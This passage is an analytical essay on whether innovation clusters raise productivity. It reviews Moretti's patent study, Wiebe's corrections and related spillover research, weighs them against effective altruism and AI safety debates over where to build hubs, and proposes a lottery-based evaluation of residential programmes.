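This can't rule out selection completely, because careers change. Suppose an engineer in Ohio makes a breakthrough and a company in San Jose hires her because of it. She files more patents after moving, but she might have done so in Ohio too. A city might also subsidise one field, which would both attract inventors and pay for more research.

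Moretti ran two further tests to address these problems. First, he followed inventors for several years before and after they moved between cities. If a larger cluster helps, their patenting should change when they arrive, whereas a rise before the move would suggest that cities were attracting inventors who were already becoming more productive. Second, he used changes in the number of inventors in other cities to predict changes in cluster size, since a local subsidy shouldn't affect the numbers elsewhere.

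Wiebe (2026) found errors in both tests and reported them in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, a comment on Moretti's paper. The test of movers didn't use the change in cluster size that came from moving. The code for the second test didn't sort the data by city, so it sometimes subtracted one city's figure from another's instead of comparing the same city in two years. After Wiebe corrected the errors, neither test found a statistically significant effect.

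Wiebe's *Moretti replication published in AER* says that Coefficient Giving had hired him to extend Moretti's study, which was its main evidence on technology clusters when it funded work on housing policy. *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the journal that published Moretti's study had accepted Wiebe's comment. Moretti was one of the referees.

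The corrected tests don't rule out an effect from clusters. Wiebe points out that the data may record moves that never happened, which would make a real effect look smaller. For example, the code treated Paul H. Hamisch, Jr. and Sr. as one inventor. If two people with the same name live in different cities, they can look like one person who keeps moving. Inventors in larger clusters still patent more, but Moretti's study no longer gives good evidence that cluster size is the cause.

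### Are patents from larger clusters any better?

Moretti also found that inventors in larger clusters produced better patents, judging by how often later patents cited them. This result depended heavily on how he handled patents with no citations.

He used the logarithm of citations, but zero has no logarithm, so he added 0.00001 first. On that scale, going from no citations to one counts as a rise of 11.5, while going from one to two counts as only 0.69. Inventors in larger clusters were more likely to get at least one citation, and the method gave that first citation enormous weight. When Wiebe used a method that weights extra citations more evenly, doubling a cluster's size was associated with about 5 per cent fewer citations per patent.

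Wiebe suggests that firms in large clusters may file more low-quality patents to use in lawsuits. But part of the decline comes from how he measured quality. He divided a patent's citations among its inventors but counted the whole patent for each of them, so a patent with two inventors and ten citations scores five. Larger clusters have larger teams, which lowers their scores. When he kept Moretti's way of dividing patents and added 1 instead of 0.00001, the decline was much smaller and could have been due to chance. There is therefore only weak evidence that quality rises with cluster size or that it falls by much.

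The results also differ between prolific inventors and everyone else. For the bottom 90 per cent, Wiebe estimated an elasticity of -0.0346, or about 2 per cent fewer patents per inventor when a cluster doubles. He suggests that less productive inventors get crowded out. That may be right, but Moretti's data rank inventors by their lifetime patents, so someone who becomes prolific because of a large cluster counts as a top inventor, while someone who gains nothing from it stays in the bottom group. This sorting could exaggerate the difference between the groups.

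### What does a newcomer do for people already there?

*Marshall meets Bartik* (Murata and Nakajima, 2026) uses different evidence to support the idea that inventors help their neighbours. It looks at what happened to local inventors when a top inventor, someone in the top 5 per cent for patents over the previous ten years, moved nearby. The study divides the United States into 716 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a labour market, and finds 9,178 such moves between 1977 and 2009.

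Top inventors may choose places that are about to do well, so Murata and Nakajima used state taxes to predict where inventors would go. If New Jersey raises taxes on high earners, some inventors move to California for a reason that has little to do with California's research. They found that one more top inventor raised patenting by local inventors by 6 per cent. The rise was 4 per cent among locals who did not work for the newcomer's organisation and had not invented anything with the newcomer. The 4 per cent figure is better evidence of a spillover, because a newcomer's colleagues might file more patents simply by joining the newcomer's project.

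These percentages can't apply everywhere. An average zone had about 86 local patents a year, so 6 per cent is roughly five patents. But the zone around Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, averaged more than 4,300. One arrival there would have to produce 260 extra patents a year, which isn't believable. The estimate may apply better to a star's effect on a smaller place.

The method also assumes that tax changes in one state affect patenting in another only through the inventors who move. If a company responds to higher taxes in New Jersey by sending a whole research project to California, the method would also attribute the project's effect on patenting to the inventors who moved.

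Manufacturing provides similar evidence. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2008) studied how large new factories affected existing ones in the same county. A trade magazine had published the county each company chose and the one or two runners-up. The paper used factories in the runner-up counties to estimate what would have happened without the new factory.

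Five years after the opening, existing factories in the winning counties got 12 per cent more output from the same labour, equipment and materials than those in the losing ones. The gain was larger for factories whose workers and technology were similar to the new plant's, as the theory of spillovers predicts. But wages for workers of a given skill rose too, so the factories' owners kept only part of the gain.

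Runner-up counties are a much better comparison than average ones because the company seriously considered them too. But a company may choose the county it expects to grow faster. A giant factory can also bring suppliers and roads with it, which a new research office doesn't.

Giroud, Lenzu and colleagues found that large plant openings also raised productivity at factories hundreds of miles away, if the firm that owned them had another plant near the opening. So a firm may learn something in one place and use it elsewhere. Comparing neighbouring factories with those in other counties therefore misses part of the total gain, and people don't all have to live in the cluster to benefit from it.

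### Does it matter who is in the next office?

Studies of whole cities can't easily show how people help each other. Christian Catalini's 2018 paper *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* examined this more directly by studying laboratories on the Jussieu science campus in Paris. Asbestos removal forced the laboratories to move between buildings over many years. They had little control over who their new neighbours were, so Catalini could compare pairs that ended up close together with pairs that didn't.

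Sharing a location made two laboratories about 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. The effect was strongest for pairs that would otherwise have had the most trouble finding each other. Laboratories that were later moved apart didn't collaborate any less. This suggests that people mainly need to be close to find a partner, and can then keep working together from a distance.

Catalini's multiple of 3.5 and Moretti's 5 per cent measure different things, so the first isn't necessarily the larger effect. Few pairs of laboratories work together, so even a large multiple may mean only a few extra projects, and some of these may replace work with other people. Catalini's scientists also stayed on one campus when they moved, so the result is better evidence about how to arrange a building than about which city to live in.

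Laboratories that shared a location also became more alike in their topics and in the papers they cited, while separated ones became less alike. This supports the worry that people in a hub come to think alike. Joint work between neighbouring laboratories included more weak projects as well as more excellent ones, probably because neighbours can easily try out an idea and can put more effort into a good one.

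In their 2022 paper *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, David Atkin, Keith Chen and Anton Popov used smartphone location data from Silicon Valley to detect when people from different firms were in the same place, then checked whether the firms later cited each other's patents. Firms that already have a reason to use each other's ideas will meet more often anyway. To get around this, the economists looked at meetings between workers at neighbouring firms in unrelated industries. If two offices are near the same cafés, for example, their workers will run into each other more, whatever they work on.

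One study used phone location data and found that meetings between workers at different firms substantially increased citations between those firms. This is some of the best evidence that chance encounters spread knowledge, but two phones being in the same café doesn't prove that their owners spoke. A citation shows that knowledge probably moved between firms, but that knowledge may not have led to a better invention.

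### Is it the city or the employer?

Recent research suggests that big cities raise wages less than they appear to. People in big cities earn more partly because they are more skilled and partly because big cities have employers that pay well wherever they operate. In posts about joint research, Nimier-David (2025) reported that location alone explained only 2 to 5 per cent of wage differences between places. Differences between workers explained 30 per cent and those between employers 17 per cent. The remaining half came from skilled workers and high-paying employers being in the same places.

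After accounting for employers, the researchers found an elasticity of wages to city size of 0.007, which means that doubling a city's population would raise wages by about 0.5 per cent. Without accounting for employers, they would have found an elasticity two to three times as large.

This doesn't contradict a larger effect for inventors, since most workers don't depend on new research and a city's population isn't the same as the number of people in one field. But it raises a question about what should count as a gain from location. Suppose a programmer moves from a small town to Seattle and gets a better job at a firm that has no office in the town. This method attributes the higher wage to the firm, even though the programmer had to move to get it. The method understates the city's effect if the firm is productive only because it is in Seattle, but not if the firm would do just as well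 in the town.

### Who gains when someone moves?

As well as the mover's own gain, a government or funder has to count the effects on other people in both clusters.

If Moretti's elasticity is causal and an inventor in the city with 100 inventors produces one unit a year, an inventor in the city with 900 produces 1.16. Someone who moves from the smaller city to the larger therefore gains 0.16 units a year. The move makes the larger cluster about 0.11 per cent bigger, which raises each inventor's output there by only 0.0075 per cent, or 0.08 units across all 900. But it also shrinks the smaller cluster by 1 per cent, and the remaining inventors there lose about 0.07 units between them.

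The gains and losses to other people nearly cancel, so society gains about 0.17, only slightly more than the mover does. This depends on the elasticity being the same in both places. The table shows how the result changes if the elasticity differs, with the mover's own gain held fixed.

| Elasticity in the small and large clusters | Mover gains | People in the large cluster gain | People left behind lose | Total gain |
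|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0676 in both | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 0.0192 small, 0.1432 large | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 0.1432 small, 0.0192 large | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

If each extra person matters more in a large cluster, moving people there helps society much more than it helps the movers. If large clusters are already saturated, the losses in the small cluster can cancel most of the movers' gains. If the mover's gain in the last row were slightly smaller, the move would make society worse off even though the mover benefited.

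Moretti found that the elasticity was about the same in clusters of every size. But Wiebe found that the code assumed clusters of different sizes all started from the same level of patenting. After he fixed this, the elasticity was 0.0192 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.1432 in the largest (second row).

This change more than doubled the estimated loss from equalising clusters, to about 24 per cent of patents, or 35 per cent if he ranked clusters across all fields and years together. When he included all inventors and weighted patents by citations, the loss was about 12 per cent, close to Moretti's original figure. All of these estimates hold only if cluster size causes the difference in patenting, which the other corrections put in doubt.

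### Should governments try to create new clusters?

Some economists think the United States should spread its technology industry more widely. In *Jump-Starting America* (2019), Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called for far more federal research spending, much of it in new technology centres, and listed 102 places that might be suitable. The same year, two Washington think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, published *The Case for Growth Centers*. It reported that five metropolitan areas accounted for about 90 per cent of the growth in America's most innovative industries between 2005 and 2017, and proposed heavy support for eight to ten new centres elsewhere.

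Both proposals are based on the idea that people gain from being near each other, and would put enough money into selected cities for them to reach critical mass, rather than spread researchers evenly. Moretti's estimate of an 11 per cent loss is for a country with no large clusters at all, so it is far too pessimistic as a forecast of the loss from either proposal. In the example with two cities, moving 50 of the 900 inventors to the smaller city would reduce total output by only about 0.7 per cent.

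If the government pays for new researchers instead of moving existing ones, and the elasticity is the same everywhere, a new researcher in the smaller city adds about 14 per cent less than one in the larger city, counting the benefit to colleagues. The smaller city is still the better choice if salaries and offices there are more than 14 per cent cheaper. With Wiebe's corrected elasticities, the gap widens to about 23 per cent. A smaller city could also make up for the gap by recruiting people who would never have moved to San Francisco, as local AI safety groups hope to do.

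Supporters of new centres also have aims that patents don't measure. They want good jobs in places that have lost industries, and wider political support for spending on science. A government can reasonably accept a small loss of innovation to achieve these aims, but it should expect some of the chosen cities to fall short of critical mass.

Others would prefer to let more workers live in cities that are already productive, mainly by allowing more homes there. Works in Progress' *Agglomeration benefits are here to stay* argues that Americans could be thousands of dollars richer if moving around were less expensive, even though much of the wage gap between cities reflects differences in workers' skill. But one prominent estimate of the national gain from such a policy has not held up. Market Urbanism's *An Autopsy of Hsieh & Moretti (2019)?* describes how the economist Greaney found mistakes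 in the model that Hsieh and Moretti used. In the corrected model, loosening building rules in three leading cities would raise national output by just 0.02 per cent.

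## Did the people in the debate use cluster economics well?

Hardly anyone arguing about hubs cited this research. The table compares eight texts by the benefit each writer expected from proximity, the evidence they gave and the decision they wanted to guide. Seven were discussed earlier, and the eighth, *What's the theory of change of "Come to the bay over the summer!"?* (2022), is a post encouraging effective altruists to spend a summer in Berkeley.

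| Text | Benefit claimed for proximity | Evidence cited | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours' guide to success (2017, reposted 2025) | Higher productivity in an industry's hub | Patents and top scientists in ten huge regions | Where an ambitious person should live |
| *Location Discussion Takeaways* (2020) | Ideas, job changes, chance meetings, friends | A review of research on distributed teams | Where MIRI and the rationalists should be |
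| Centre for Effective Altruism (2021) | None | Counts of highly engaged people | Which groups' organisers to pay |
| Comparison of 21 places (2022) | "Network effects" | City rankings and war forecasts | Where to start or expand a hub |
| East Coast proposal (2022) | Easier recruiting, travel and contact with specialists | University rankings and flight times | Where to base new organisations |
| *What's the theory of change* (2022) | Advice, contacts, unpublished information, motivation | The author's own visit | Whether to spend a summer in Berkeley |
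| *There should be more AI safety hubs* (2025 or later) | Motivation and stimulation in a shared office | A map of technology workers | Whether to open more offices |
| *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* (2026) | Networking, mostly in the first one to three months | The author's own experience | Whether remote workers should live in a hub |

Only the 80,000 Hours guide has figures on clustering, and they are weak evidence of what anyone would gain by moving. mingyuan's source on distributed teams was a sensible choice for MIRI's decision about its own staff, but it couldn't show whether 400 people at different organisations gain from sharing a city.

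A few people did bring economics into the comments. One EA Forum user wanted funders to help people relocate, and cited a study of a volcanic eruption that destroyed some nearby houses. Young people who had to move ended up better educated and earning more. This suggests that people can be too reluctant to move, but not that they should all move to the same place.

In a comment on the 2026 post about expensive areas, Michael Goff, who reviews research on cities, found it puzzling that urban concentration mattered more to the economy than ever, despite better telecommunications. But he thought effective altruism would need influence in more than a handful of superstar cities to change culture and politics, so he didn't apply the economic finding to every goal.

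Coefficient Giving pays for Goff's review, though Goff writes in *Urban Scaling Reconsidered* that the funder has no editorial control. It also hired Wiebe to extend Moretti's study. Coefficient Giving has therefore paid for some of the most careful work on clusters while also funding several AI safety offices, but it doesn't seem to have said whether that work affects which offices it funds.

### Did anyone argue for "network effects"?

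The comparison of 21 places called network effects the whole point of a hub, but it didn't estimate what an extra person would add in any of them. The East Coast proposal used the phrase in a footnote to sum up the case for doing AI work in the Bay Area. It also expressed doubt that remote workers gained enough from local network effects to justify the rent, but it gave no figure either.

*There should be more AI safety hubs* mentions "agglomeration" in only one sentence, as a reason why new offices might do harm. The author deserves credit for raising the objection but neither supports nor answers it, so a reader can't tell whether the loss would be 1 per cent of a researcher's output or half of it.

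mingyuan used less economic vocabulary but came closer to an economic argument. The list in *Location Discussion Takeaways* covers all three of Duranton and Puga's mechanisms. People learn from each other face to face, find better matches by changing jobs, and can pay for things like childcare and deliveries that are scarce in isolated places. What's missing is any idea of how large these benefits are, or whether they level off once a community has 100 people.

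Abram Demski noticed this gap in 2020 and asked in *One hub, or many?* for links to any earlier modelling of the trade-off. Duranton and Puga had described models of a similar trade-off for cities in 2003.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's 2021 list of key locations directed money to the largest communities, as cluster economics might recommend, but staff narrowed the programme mainly to save their own time, not because they thought people in those places would be more productive together. Concentrating on 16 places would have saved time even if nobody there benefited from having neighbours.

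### Do the findings apply to a field this small?

Someone who looked up the economics in 2022 would probably have found summaries of Moretti's study. Jotwell, where academics review recent research, reported that a computer scientist patents 23 per cent more in the Bay Area than in an average cluster. A move from Gainesville, Florida, to Richmond, Virginia, would bring 12 per cent more patents. SSTI, a group that promotes regional technology development, reported that movers' patenting hadn't already been rising before they moved. Wiebe later found an error in the test of movers. So citing Moretti's study, the best known, would have made the case for Berkeley sound stronger than it was.

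Even a sound estimate would be hard to apply. Moretti studied about 100 times as many inventors as there were AI safety workers in the rough 2025 count. It also isn't obvious who belongs to a safety researcher's cluster. Suppose Berkeley has 400 safety researchers and another city has 30. If only safety researchers count, Moretti's elasticity implies that each one in Berkeley produces about 19 per cent more than one in the other city. If all computer scientists count, and the Bay Area has three times as many as the other city, the gain is about 8 per cent.

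The choice of elasticity matters even more. *Urban Scaling* (Goff 2026) describes a theoretical model by the physicist Bettencourt in which a city's total output grows with the 7/6 power of its population, so doubling the population raises output per person by about 12 per cent. The equivalent is about 5 per cent for Moretti's top inventors and 0.5 per cent for wages in the recent study that accounted for employers. These figures measure different things, so they don't provide a single estimate of the gain from clustering that can be applied to Berkeley.

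Another problem is that chance alone can sometimes make larger places look more productive than small ones, as Gomez-Lievano (2024) notes. Suppose one researcher in 100 makes a discovery worth 1,000 units, wherever they live, and everyone else produces one unit. A group of ten has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a discoverer, so a typical small group produces one unit per person. A hub of 300 will typically have three discoverers and produce about 11 units per person, so it looks about 11 times as productive even though location makes no difference. The same may be true of AI safety if a few results account for most of the field's value.

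The number of employers also matters. Suppose each employer has a 10 per cent chance of suiting a particular researcher. The researcher then has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one good match among five nearby employers, and a 65 per cent chance among ten. Going from 50 employers to 100 adds only half a percentage point. A field with few employers might therefore gain more from growth than the large industries in Moretti's data, so his estimate could be too low for AI safety, though it could also be too high.

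Moretti also found that workers who lose their jobs find new ones far more easily in big cities than in smaller places, according to Fortune (2024). This supports mingyuan's argument that the Bay Area gives people somewhere to go if they leave a community organisation. But if a safety researcher loses a grant and takes a job at an advertising company, the field loses a researcher even though that person has found work.

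A closer parallel might be Rochester, New York, where Kodak was the main employer, because AI safety also depends on a few funders and employers. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Moretti calls the city a natural experiment in how inventors fare when a cluster's size changes dramatically for outside reasons. But even there, the collapse of a dominant employer can hurt everyone else by weakening the local economy, as well as by leaving them with fewer colleagues.

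Patents are also a poor measure of what people in the field want to achieve. Safety researchers may do their most useful work by persuading a company to delay a model, or by showing colleagues that an approach won't work. If a safety technique also makes AI systems more powerful, Oliver Habryka would see harm in it, but a patent count could still record it as a gain.

Cluster economics applies even less well to community growth. Moretti's data include only people who patented something, so they can't show how many others would have become inventors if they had lived near a cluster. The argument for local groups is largely about the equivalent people, who would get involved if there were a group nearby. Vaniver thought in 2020 that rationalists gained from concentration when they wanted to get work done and from dispersion when they wanted to recruit. Patent studies are relevant only to his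 claim about getting work done.

Smaller studies probably apply better to this debate. Catalini's study of Paris laboratories and Chai and Freeman's study of conferences involved scientists choosing whom to work with, much as AI safety researchers do. Both studies support shared offices and long visits more clearly than permanent moves, since people seem to need proximity mainly to find collaborators. Remote work may have weakened the gains from clustering since then, but Goff calls the evidence ambiguous.

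### Which mistakes kept coming back?

People on both sides often used an average when they needed a marginal figure. The 80,000 Hours guide shows how productive the residents of successful regions are, not what one more resident would gain. The East Coast proposal makes a similar mistake by adding up the universities of a whole region.

Others were more careful. One writer, in a 2026 post about expensive areas, asked what a hub adds after the first one to three months, which is the right question for someone who has already made the useful contacts. The critic of the 2021 key locations asked what more staff time would add in places where capable organisers were already doing well.

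According to MIT Sloan, Gruber, Johnson and Moretti found that the productivity gains from a density of scientists generally exceed the extra costs, except at the highest densities. Berkeley could easily be one of those exceptions for AI safety, so the general result doesn't settle whether to add another office there.

A related mistake is to treat the best case as the usual one. A commenter on the 2026 post reasoned that moving somewhere cheap can save a person no more than they spend, while moving to a boomtown could multiply their impact by ten or more. Even Moretti's original figure for the Bay Area was 23 per cent. More usefully, another commenter reported that living in San Francisco cost them about $1,100 a month more than living in a non-hub place in Europe, and that over half of the difference was for an office. For a researcher whose work is worth $120,000 a year, an 11 per cent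 gain in productivity would cover the extra cost. The commenter thought the office helped a lot but wouldn't claim with confidence that it was worth the money.

Supporters of hubs often treated benefits to the person who moves as benefits to the field. Most of the benefits in *What's the theory of change* go to the visitor, who earns people's trust, gets favours and hears about fellowships and jobs. One commenter said the post was close to a generic guide to social climbing, and another noted that some of this networking is at least partly zero-sum.

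*Cat Diffusion*, an essay by a rationalist who had moved to San Francisco, avoids this mistake by counting the loss to the group left behind. It compares people who leave for the Bay Area to a clever cat that moves in with an even cleverer one, leaving its less capable brother to struggle with the mice at home. The author argues that people usually do more good in a small group, where they contribute a larger share of the total.

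But a person can contribute a larger share of a group's output without producing more. If everyone produces one unit, a member of a group of ten contributes 10 per cent of the total, while a member of a hub of 300 contributes a third of 1 per cent. The argument works only if the person who leaves was doing something nobody else there could do as well. That is plausible for a group's only organiser, but much less so for its tenth member.

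The evidence also came mostly from people with a striking story. mingyuan relied on the relaunch of LessWrong, but acknowledged having only one such story. People who moved to Berkeley and started nothing have less to write about. Stories of talent drain have the same bias.

*What's the theory of change* corrected this unusually well in a June 2023 update. There, the author admitted being overconfident and said that much of the value had depended on their personality, daily activities and access to offices. Other people often got much less from a visit. In the discussion under *Small EA Groups and Invisible Impact*, a commenter who thought organisers could often do more good elsewhere labelled the evidence "n=2!", which made clear that it came from only two cases.

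Surveys can show whether visitors to a hub were pleased, but not what they would have achieved at home. After many effective altruists spent the summer of 2022 in the Bay Area, two people who had helped with the visits collected 53 responses. Most respondents were pleased, and the average score for recommending a visit was 7.85 out of 10. About five thought their visit hadn't been worth it, in some cases because they already lived in another hub.

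The claim about groupthink may have the least evidence behind it. *There should be more AI safety hubs* warned about groupthink but offered no measure of it. The 2026 post at least called the evidence anecdotal, and the summer post raised the same worry but expressed uncertainty about whether the Bay Area was worse than anywhere else. A commenter on the summer post thought effective altruists already worried enough about groupthink, and that it was acceptable for a few groups to get stuck on crazy ideas if a few others did exceptionally well.

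Catalini's study of the Paris laboratories shows that researchers can measure how similar neighbours' work becomes, but it doesn't show that people in Berkeley are wrong about AI.

### What study would settle more?

A residential programme such as MATS could follow the applicants it accepts and those it narrowly rejects. If 60 applicants are about equally good and 30 places are left, the programme could choose among them by lottery, so that any later difference between the two groups would be due to the programme or to chance. Comparing everyone accepted with everyone rejected would mostly show that the programme picks strong people.

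The study would need several cohorts. If 40 per cent of the rejected applicants were working in AI safety two years later, and the programme would raise that to 55 per cent, researchers would need about 170 people in each group. That would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 30 places in each lottery, reaching that number would take six cohorts, or fewer if several programmes pooled their results.

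This would test the whole programme, including its money and mentors. To isolate the effect of place, organisers could give some applicants the same stipend and mentor but have them work from home. As a simpler test, an office with a waiting list could allocate a few desks by lottery.

Researchers should measure more than jobs. They could ask independent experts to rate each person's work without knowing who attended, and record where people live and whom they work with. They could also ask every applicant the same questions about AI risk before the programme and a year later. If the residents' answers converge more than those of people working from home, living together probably made them think more alike. Researchers should also look up people's papers and employers rather than rely only on a survey, because those whose careers have gone badly are less likely to answer one.

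Even a lottery could overstate a programme's effect, because accepted applicants may take jobs that rejected ones would have got. Suppose 100 accepted and 100 rejected applicants compete for 50 jobs that employers would fill anyway. If 35 accepted applicants and 15 rejected ones get them, the programme seems to have raised employment by 20 percentage points, but the total number of people employed hasn't changed. Researchers could check for this by asking employers how good their next-best candidate was and whether they would otherwise have left the job empty.

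Researchers could use the same lottery to test for talent drain. Some applicants run local groups, so researchers could check two years later whether groups whose organisers won a place are less likely to still meet than groups whose organisers didn't. One programme may have too few organisers for a clear answer, but several could combine their records.
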